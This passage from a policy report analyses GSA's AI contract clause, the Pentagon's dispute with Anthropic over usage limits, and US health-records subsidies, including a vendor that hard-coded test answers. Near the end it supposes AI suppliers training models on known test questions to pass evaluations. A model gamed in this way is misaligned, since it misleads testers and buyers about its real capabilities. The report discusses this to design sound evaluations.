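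The draft required contractors to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours, send daily updates until it was resolved, and keep the forensic evidence for at least 90 days (Holland & Knight, 2026).

GSA published a revision on 17 June under a new title that referred to safeguarding data within language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision retreated from the "any lawful" licence and limited what a supplier might owe after a termination. It also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause. The chance to fix the problem lowers *p*, and the limit on what the supplier owes lowers *L*.

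Other terms remained demanding. The June draft required 30 days' notice before material changes such as switching model providers, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). The main contractor also had to pass the draft's flow-down terms on to the whole supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that this included developers and operators with no part in the main contract.

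### The terms suppliers objected to

GSA held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments by its August deadline. Some companies warned that they might have to sell to the government outside GSA, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (K. Sophie Will, FedScoop, 2026).

The most serious dispute was over who should be responsible for a model the contractor did not build. Palantir, which offers customers other companies' models through its own platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's system does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of GSA contractors, argued that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality, stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing content, or force the provider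 to disclose as many of a model's intermediate steps as the draft required.

These are good arguments against making a contractor guarantee a model's every output, but weaker ones against making it choose models carefully. Palantir decides which models to offer, can test them first, and is the company under contract with the government. GSA's final text broadly follows this distinction. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause but has to use only "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

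Nvidia raised a different problem, which was that the June draft would in effect have excluded models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. A company that publishes such a model may never see any government data, so it has no reason to sign the government's terms. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer (quoted in Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

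GSA largely accepted this. The final clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. An agency's cloud host would normally have to accept the terms, but the publisher of a model that runs entirely on the contractor's own servers probably would not.

The clause also sets special rules for foreign control. Contractors need not pass these requirements down for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data, or for other open-source components. The exception doesn't cover models with only their weights published. This makes some sense for security, because outsiders can check a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering. But it excludes many models that companies would want to use, since developers often publish the weights and keep the data private.

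GSA also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles". A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy and acknowledges uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, welcomed the change because she considered the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

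Some critics still worry about political interference. The government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and still ask for documents and testing methods tied to the deleted principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that nobody knows what "ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still try to coerce a supplier, though the shorter text makes this harder. Both are concerned with suppliers' independence, but the vague wording could also reduce uptake, as unclear rules may have done with the pandemic loans.

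Under the final clause, a contractor may have to pay to decommission the system if the government terminates an order for cause, but no more than 25 percent of the value of the affected order. Suppose a supplier expects $200,000 in profit from a $2 million order, complying with the clause costs $60,000, and there is a 5 percent chance of termination. If decommissioning would cost $3 million, the supplier's expected loss without a cap would be $150,000. The terms would cost it $210,000 in total, more than its profit, so it would decline the order. With the cap, the supplier would owe at most $500,000, its expected loss would fall to $25,000, and the order would be worth taking. The government would bear the other $2.5 million, so the cap makes the terms more acceptable to suppliers by moving risk to taxpayers.

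The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but still thought parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the public sector.

### How the clause works

GSA issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may also add it to existing ones. It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a permanent rule. The public will be able to comment again on any permanent rule.

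GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent, a document tool or a similar product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause does not apply if only the contractor uses the model, for internal purposes. The clause overrides the supplier's ordinary terms of service where they conflict.

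This scope does not match OMB's definition of high-impact AI. The clause would cover a tool that summarises meeting notes, provided the notes are government data, but not a statistical model that scores benefit claims for fraud, because that is not a language model. Such a model could affect thousands of people's incomes. GSA chose a scope suited to protecting data, so the buying agency has to negotiate safety terms itself for many consequential systems that the clause does not cover.

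**Reporting violations.** A contractor must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. This duty covers only some incidents. A contractor would probably have to report a leak of veterans' records, but may not have to report that its chatbot gave a thousand veterans the wrong deadline for an appeal, because a wrong answer does not by itself breach the clause.

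A separate duty, more directly concerned with safety, gives the contractor seven days to report a material change that materially increases biased output, weakens guardrails or makes the model less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects it found (Law Zava, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, 2026). The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so an agency may have used the weaker model for weeks before it is notified. A contractor that rarely tests its product will also identify fewer changes, so the duty would work better with a testing schedule.

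**Testing and suspension.** Will reports that the government may run automated tests on the model for safety, bias, truthfulness and anything else it chooses. It can run its own benchmarks on the system as its employees use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. This is better than testing a demonstration version, because a filter or a connected database can change how a model behaves. If the results are bad, the government can suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

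The clause does not require anyone to run these tests. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, and the clause makes this easier for agencies that buy through GSA. For ordinary uses, an agency's ability to exercise its right to test depends on its staff and budget, so a small agency that buys a writing assistant may never test it.

**Replacing models.** Before a contractor replaces or withdraws a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new versions for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. The overlap lets an agency test the new version before switching, which partly solves a problem that Korea's one-off confirmation leaves open. Zava notes that the duty is weaker when another company controls the model. The contractor must then pass on notice of the change within five business days and make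 best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available.

Giving 30 days' notice is probably not a heavy burden for the large developers. On 30 September, Anthropic told customers it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November and named a replacement. Zava counts this as 61 days' notice. An agency would still need test cases ready, or it could spend most of its 30 days writing them.

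**Records of what agents do.** If an AI agent records its intermediate steps, the contractor must provide a summary of them, along with the sources the agent retrieved and a record of who had access to review the data. According to the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It could still help an investigator find out whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file, and it gives human overseers something to review. If a system lacks a required function when the contract begins, the contractor may provide an interim substitute while making best efforts to develop the function.

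### Protecting data and making models safer

The clause's title refers only to safeguarding data, and its terms on data tend to be firmer than those on how the model behaves.

| Term | What it mainly protects | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion when the contract ends | Government data | Delete the data permanently, including copies and fine-tuned weights, and document it in writing |
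| Flow-down | Government data | Pass the terms to subcontractors that handle the data |
| 72-hour notice | Mostly government data | Report a material violation of the clause |
| Seven-day notice | Safe and truthful behaviour | Report a material change for the worse after identifying it |
| Government testing | Safe and truthful behaviour | Make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Access to a new model before a switch | Safe and truthful behaviour | Make reasonable efforts to provide 15 or 30 days |
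| Accurate and objective answers | Truthful behaviour | Make reasonable efforts in design, training and configuration |
| Suspension | Both | Accept that the government can stop using the model at any time |

A supplier can comply with all of this without running a safety evaluation. The clause sets no minimum score and no entry condition like the one Japan uses for cybersecurity products. Some developers voluntarily let the government test their most capable models before release, but GSA has not made this a condition of sale.

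Data protection can still contribute to safety, because a contractor that cannot train its commercial models on agency records is less likely to expose those records to other customers. But data protection does not prevent a model from giving dangerous medical advice.

The drafting history suggests that GSA did not always need to soften its wording to keep suppliers. Suppliers' best-known complaints were about responsibility for other companies' models, political neutrality and conflicts with normal commercial terms. The testing right drew much less criticism, apart from its reference to ideological content, and GSA strengthened the right to suspend in the final text. Although suppliers resisted detailed disclosure of intermediate steps, GSA could probably ask for somewhat more evaluation, especially from developers that already test their models for their own purposes.

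### Whether suppliers have stayed

Since GSA issued the clause, several AI companies have signed or extended agreements through OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates discounts for the whole federal government. On 23 October, four days after the clause took effect, Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that a small Maryland AI firm had agreed to offer discounts until September 2028. This is mildly encouraging, because small firms have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of compliance.

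Four days later GSA announced a new agreement with Anthropic that gives agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). OpenAI had moved to usage-based pricing in its own OneGov deal (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*), but it signed in September, before the clause took effect.

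Google has not yet replaced its original deal, which charges each agency $0.47 for a year of Gemini. It has extended the deal twice, most recently until 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Google may be reluctant to accept the clause, or it may be negotiating over price, as the other companies recently did. The clause is a less likely explanation because the first extension came in September, before the clause was mandatory.

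This evidence does not prove that suppliers have accepted the new terms. The announcements of the Anthropic deal and the Google extension do not show whether the clause applies to either. If an agreement modifies an older contract, the contracting officer can decide whether to add the clause. The prices also make the companies' motives hard to judge. Google earns almost nothing directly at $0.47 per agency, so it must value something else, such as later sales or getting federal employees used to its products. A company with such motives may accept conditions that would drive away a supplier that depends on the profit from each order.

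The Multiple Award Schedule should provide better evidence, since it includes many smaller suppliers as well as the large AI companies. GSA planned to add the clause in an update called Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November. It normally makes such updates by asking existing contractors to accept a change to their contracts. JD Supra's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover* says contractors had 90 days to accept an earlier update, while Bradley (2026), a law firm, advised clients to expect 60 days for the AI clause. If GSA kept to its schedule, the period would end in early January or early February 2027, so suppliers could still be deciding in early December whether to accept the terms or leave.

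Agencies could have less choice even if contractors accept the clause, so counting acceptances when the period ends will not be enough to judge the clause's effect. A contractor might accept it but stop offering products with AI features, or replace a cheap open-weight model with a more expensive one that meets the foreign-control rules. GSA could detect such changes by comparing the AI products in its catalogue before and after the update.

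A supplier that finds the clause too burdensome can leave GSA and sell directly to another agency for now, but it may soon face similar terms there. M-25-22 applies to purchases across the civilian government, and Bradley expects the officials who write the government-wide purchasing rules to follow GSA's example.

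## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions on AI. It wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the government responded by trying to end the company's business with every federal agency and defence contractor. The department made its demand through a standard contract term, the same method GSA uses to ask suppliers to allow testing.

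### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that attack people without a human decision). These limits existed only in the contract terms, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

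In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every departmental contract for AI services.

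Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage government systems. It might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

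The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The federal personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury, the State Department and others soon followed. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

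### What each side argued

The department mainly argued that Anthropic should not decide how the military uses its models. Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. On this view, elected officials and the law already limit what the armed forces may do, and voters never chose Anthropic to add further limits.

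Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave an example. He said Anthropic's leaders stated in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing an incoming attack would hardly have time to call a supplier. After Lin's ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the department in court, similarly argued that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

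Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but it gave two reasons for keeping the limits. The technical reason was that its training and testing suggested Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued, on the basis of its values, that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still undermine democracy. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

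These positions are compatible up to a point. The government can decide what the military does while a company decides what it sells, and if they can't agree, the government can buy elsewhere. The conflict became much harder to resolve when the department threatened to punish Anthropic for refusing.

### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Amodei was writing as a competitor on the day Anthropic lost its government business, so the memo is weak evidence about what OpenAI's safeguards do.

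Hegseth's January order suggests that any company signing a new AI contract with the department would have to accept "any lawful use". A supplier could still have negotiated technical safeguards alongside that term. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, so a company's agreement did not mean that all its employees agreed.

### The rulings and the position in December 2026

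Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. It filed one in Lin's court in California and the other directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. Lin also held that the first statute covers covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on contract terms. Michael weakened the government's case when he emailed Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, two days after writing the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

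The D.C. Circuit was more deferential, refusing in April to suspend the second designation and upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms rather than to its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

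| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | No federal agency may use its products | Unlawful for agencies to carry out (California, August) |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | No military contractor may do any business with it | Unlawful; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
| Designation under the first statute | Excluded from national security systems | Unlawful (California, August) |
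| Designation under the 2018 supply-chain security law | Claude excluded from the department's supply chain | Upheld (D.C. Circuit, September) |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

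At the start of December, the department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while civilian agencies could buy it. GSA had signed a new discount agreement with Anthropic in October. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), so either part of this arrangement could change.

Neither court doubted that the department may choose another AI supplier, but they disagreed about what else it may do to a company that rejects its terms.

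### How much leverage the department had

The contract itself gave the department fairly little leverage because it was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, Anthropic must have expected at least that much revenue, so the contract accounted for no more than 5 percent of it and probably far less.

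The dispute put at risk other Anthropic business worth at least 20 times the contract's annual value. The company expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department. More than 100 business customers told it they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

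Anthropic had an interest in giving a high estimate. The government pointed out that the company's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the court had already blocked most of the measures. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may be a better test. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which goes further than the upheld designation requires.

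The earlier rule for when a firm accepts a condition, *s* > *c* + *pL*, assumes that a firm that refuses loses only the public money. If there is also a chance *q* that the government punishes a refusal, at a cost of *R* to the firm, the firm accepts if

*s* + *qR* > *c* + *pL*.

Suppose a supplier keeps 30 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. A $100 million contract then earns it $30 million a year. If the punishment would cost it $2 billion in revenue, *R* is $600 million, and a 50 percent chance of punishment makes the expected loss from refusing $300 million, ten times the profit from the contract. Anthropic refused anyway, so it either doubted that the government would follow through or put a very high value on the two limits. A smaller supplier that depended on defence contractors would probably have signed.

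The department also depended on Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and allowed six months for the transition. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cites. A buyer that needs the product has less power to dictate terms, whether it wants more safeguards or fewer.

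### Buying power works in both directions

Buyers can use purchasing conditions to require whatever they want. Hegseth's January order applied to every new AI contract in the department without a new law. An order requiring an independent evaluation in every contract could have taken effect just as quickly.

Removing a safeguard can cost a supplier less than adding one. Anthropic could have satisfied the department by deleting two prohibitions, which would have required no engineering work, whereas a supplier that has to evaluate a model must pay testers and wait for results. Governments may therefore find it easier to use procurement to remove contractual limits than to introduce new safety practices. Refusals trained into a model are harder to remove than contractual limits, because someone has to change the model or supply a different one.

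A demand for fewer restrictions is sometimes reasonable, because a filter that suits the general public may hinder people whose job is to study dangerous diseases. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to adapt the model to the agency's mission.

The dispute also raises doubts about how long contractual safeguards last. The department had used Claude under the two prohibitions without treating them as a security risk, and had praised Claude's performance. It then changed its policy, even though Claude's limits had stayed the same or loosened. A legislature can also weaken a safety law, but it usually has to do so openly and by a vote. However, a new government does not always reverse the old one's purchasing rules. Most of OMB's safeguards for high-impact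 AI survived the change of administration in 2025.

### What a military dispute says about testing and reporting

One could object that the dispute was about war and surveillance, and that a government can insist on a free hand in both while still requiring suppliers to test their products. The case itself offers good evidence for this. The department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the department approves it for operations. They give it prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic also went through 18 months of vetting to get a top-secret facility clearance. Neither side tried to drop these checks during the dispute. The department wanted the tests for its own reasons, and Anthropic accepted demanding entry conditions to win the work.

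The objection is much weaker when applied to human oversight. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare in effect requires a person to stay involved in the decision to kill, although here the seller was imposing the requirement on the buyer. The department pressed Anthropic to give up the same kind of safeguard that OMB requires civilian agencies to adopt for high-impact AI.

Evaluation was also part of the argument, because Anthropic based its technical case on its own testing. Finding a system unfit for a task protects people only if someone then stops it from being used for that task. Under an "all lawful uses" term, the buyer alone decides whether to do so. This may work for a department with its own testers, but a small agency could easily miss or ignore a supplier's warning.

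The most worrying implications of the case are for incident reporting. One reason Michael gave for the designation was that an Anthropic executive had asked another supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to it. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so asking questions is one of the few ways it could learn that its model had failed. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. They may also become more careful about raising problems privately. A government that wants incident reports from its suppliers should probably promise in the contract not to hold good-faith questions or reports against them when it next assesses whether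 they can be trusted.

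## US payments to hospitals for certified health records software

The closest precedent for an AI adoption subsidy with safety conditions is a US programme for electronic health records, the software that stores patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. Congress created the programme in February 2009 through the HITECH Act, part of that year's economic stimulus package. From 2011, the government paid hospitals and doctors who adopted federally certified software and used it in ways the government specified, a condition known as "meaningful use". The share of non-federal hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4 percent in 2008 to 83.8 percent in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*.

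### The payments and the conditions

*The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports that 98 percent of US hospitals took part over the life of the programme and received $21.8 billion, while 60 percent of eligible office-based providers took part and received $16.2 billion. Roughly 5,000 hospitals were eligible, so those that took part received an average of more than $4 million each. An individual provider could receive up to $63,750 between 2011 and 2021, according to *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges*.

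Vendors and users had to meet different conditions. A vendor had to attest that its software met the government's criteria, and the software had to pass tests by an accredited independent body. A hospital could then choose from the products that had passed without having to judge the software, much as small firms in Singapore choose from pre-approved AI tools.

Hospitals and doctors had to meet the meaningful-use requirements, which the government planned to raise in three stages. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* describes the first two. In stage 1, clinicians had to meet 15 core objectives for recording and reporting clinical information, such as keeping an up-to-date list of each patient's allergies. Stage 2 required more functions and encouraged clinicians to use the information to improve care.

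From 2015 the government also cut payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, to hospitals and doctors that did not join the programme. Unlike Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, they could be almost certain that refusing would cost them money, because Congress had written the penalties into law years in advance. A practice that billed Medicare $300,000 a year and faced a 2 percent cut would lose $6,000 a year by refusing. The high uptake is therefore weaker evidence of what hospitals would accept for a subsidy alone.

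To make compliance easier, the government funded 62 regional extension centres to help providers adopt the software and allocated $657 million to them in 2010, according to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*. That is about $10.6 million per centre and less than 2 percent of the eventual cost of the incentive payments. Similar centres could help small firms arrange an AI evaluation, which would reduce the compliance cost without weakening the test.

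### How much adoption the programme caused

Many hospitals might have bought the software without the payments. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) tested this by comparing short-term acute-care hospitals, the only ones eligible under the law, with ineligible hospitals, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. They used difference-in-differences, a method also used to assess Korea's AI voucher, on national data from before and after the programme began.

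| | Average yearly rise, 2008–10 | Average yearly rise, 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Adler-Milstein and Jha attribute the difference between the two changes, nearly 8 percentage points a year, to the Act. On this estimate, the programme caused a little over half of the adoption at eligible hospitals after 2011. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports that Adler-Milstein sees the result as an answer to critics who think hospitals would have adopted the software on their own.

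The method assumes that, without the money, adoption would have sped up by the same number of percentage points in both groups. This is a strong assumption, because the ineligible hospitals started from almost nothing. Their yearly gains rose 33-fold, while those of the eligible hospitals rose only about fourfold. The method could instead understate the effect, because the programme gave vendors a reason to improve their products, which may have persuaded some ineligible hospitals to buy them.

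*Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove et al., 2015) gives a less favourable estimate for independent hospitals. Adoption among them rose from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011, and the paper estimates that it would have reached 67 percent without the Act, which therefore accounted for about a third of the increase. Adoption would have reached 77 percent by 2013 anyway, so the Act sped it up by about two years. Because the government also paid hospitals that would have adopted without the subsidy, each additional adoption cost about $48 million.

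The two studies are hard to compare. Dranove and colleagues' study ends in 2011, when the payments had only just begun, and it evidently counted simpler systems as electronic records, since other data put adoption in 2008 below 10 percent. The programme seems to have sped up adoption considerably, but also to have paid for a lot of software that hospitals would have bought anyway.

Both studies estimate the effect of the whole package, including the money, the certification, the meaningful-use requirements and the threat of penalties, so neither isolates the effect of the conditions. The designer of an AI grant would most want a comparison with hospitals that received the same money without conditions, but there was no such group. Still, with 98 percent of hospitals taking part, the conditions can't have driven many away. The government also got something from the hospitals that would have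 bought software anyway, because they had to choose a certified product and report how they used it.

Office-based doctors were harder to attract. Sixty percent of eligible providers took part in the programme at some point. By early 2024, 78 percent of office-based doctors used certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The two figures cover somewhat different groups, but they suggest that some doctors bought a certified product and never claimed the subsidy. The meaningful-use requirements did not apply to those doctors, but the certification criteria still shaped the software they used. A condition on the product can therefore protect people even when their doctor or employer declines the subsidy.

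### Stage 2 and the smaller hospitals

Stage 2 began in 2014. Vendors first had to upgrade their products and have them certified again, and many hospitals and doctors could not install the new versions in time. In response, the government let affected providers report with older software in 2014. In 2015 it shortened that year's reporting period to 90 days and reduced the number of objectives.

Adoption kept rising through these years, so the tougher requirements did not make hospitals abandon electronic records. It is much less clear how many hospitals would have left the programme without the concessions and penalties. A hospital that had already collected its first payments could leave the programme and keep the software.

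Similar delays could affect AI grants, since AI products change far more often than health records software. If every new version needed a new certificate, a grant recipient could miss a deadline through no fault of its own. A scheme could avoid this by accepting the previous certificate for a fixed period while the tester examines the update.

Early evaluations found that small, rural, independent and for-profit hospitals adopted electronic records more slowly than large, urban hospitals and those in a hospital group, according to *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*. More than 90 percent of non-federal acute-care hospitals had a system within a decade, but researchers still find gaps in the more advanced functions, partly because smaller hospitals have less capital.

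Fixed compliance costs probably made this worse, since a hospital with 25 beds has to configure the software, train its staff and document its use much as a hospital with 500 beds does. In an AI scheme, a flat grant for evaluation costs would help small recipients more than a grant set as a percentage of their spending.

### Safety after installation

The programme succeeded in spreading the software, but that does not show that it made patients safer. Testing bodies reviewed products before hospitals installed them. The rules also called for testing in real-world use, but *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* concludes that the evaluations after installation "were never effective".

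A hospital has to set up certified software after buying it. Staff decide, for example, which warnings appear and which ones a doctor can dismiss. The same product might therefore block a dangerous dose in one hospital and accept it in another.

A US non-profit, the Leapfrog Group, runs a test that can detect such differences. Hospital staff enter orders for fictional patients, including some that would cause serious harm, and count how many of these the system catches. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (David Classen and colleagues, 2020) found that the average score rose from 54 percent in 2009 to 66 percent in 2018, when systems still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the programme. Hospitals also chose whether to take the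 test, and those that did may have been more careful than average.

An AI grant could require a similar test on the recipient's own system. A clinic using AI to draft prescriptions could test it on 50 fictional patients after installation and again after each major update. This would take staff time, but it would test the system used in patients' care.

Critics have called meaningful use a "check the box" programme, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations*. Officials defined success by processes, such as adopting secure email and counting messages, and did not require better results for patients. The requirements often did not fit how clinicians worked. The programme also failed to spread more advanced functions, such as using data to guide decisions. Adler-Milstein and Jha cautioned that serious problems remained with usability and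 with exchanging records between systems, Healthcare Dive reported.

Doctors complained that the software took time away from patients. For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 doctors and found that they spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. Doctors would have to do some of that work on paper too, and the study did not separate the effect of the meaningful-use requirements from that of the software. Still, clinicians who have to fill in fields to earn a payment have less time to catch the software's errors, such as a suggestion of the wrong drug.

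The requirements were mostly about processes because officials could count them. An official can easily confirm that a practice sent a certain number of messages, but judging whether patients got better care requires years of data and adjustments for how ill they were. Officials running AI schemes are similarly tempted to measure human oversight by counting approvals. One fairly cheap solution would be to insert known errors into the AI's output from time to time and measure how many the human reviewers catch.

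In 2017 Adler-Milstein acknowledged that HITECH might not feel like money well spent, but expected that it would seem so in a decade, as the software improved (Medical Xpress, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*, 2017). Nearly ten years later, the evidence that the programme increased adoption is much stronger than the evidence that it improved safety.

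### How eClinicalWorks passed the test

In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest US vendors of health records software, settled a lawsuit alleging that it had obtained its certificate falsely. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the certification test checked whether the software could use standardised drug codes. The government alleged that the company typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the software instead of programming it to retrieve any code from a complete database.

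The government also alleged that in some situations the software did not reliably record orders for scans or check for dangerous drug combinations, which could have harmed patients. It said the software also lacked required functions for moving patient data to another vendor's product, which would have made it harder for customers to switch.

The company and three founders agreed to pay $154.92 million, and three other employees paid $80,000 between them. The settlement also covered allegations that the company paid customers to promote its product. No court determined whether the company was liable.

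Doctors had claimed the incentive payments, but the government used the False Claims Act to pursue the vendor for causing the false claims. It has since also used the Act against defence contractors that misstated their cybersecurity. It made sense for the vendor to bear the risk of repayment, because it knew how it had built the software and its customers could hardly have found out. An AI subsidy could likewise make suppliers liable when they mislead a tester. Small firms would then have less reason to fear having to repay the subsidy over a fault they could not see.

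The case began when a whistleblower, Brendan Delaney, sued on the US government's behalf. Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City's government, received about $30 million of the settlement. Such rewards give insiders a strong motive to report fraud, but a government can't count on someone coming forward.

AI suppliers that knew the test questions in advance could cheat in a similar way by training a model on the answers. A tester could make this harder by keeping the questions secret and writing new ones for each test. Preparing 16 codes would have helped little if the certifying body had picked drug codes at random from the full database.

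The settlement imposed stronger safety duties on eClinicalWorks than the original certification had. For five years, an independent organisation had to assess the company's quality controls and report every six months. The company also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, list those problems on its customer website and provide updated software for free. An AI scheme might want ongoing conditions like these from the start, but the government secured them from this vendor only after the alleged fraud.

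### Disclosure rules for predictive tools

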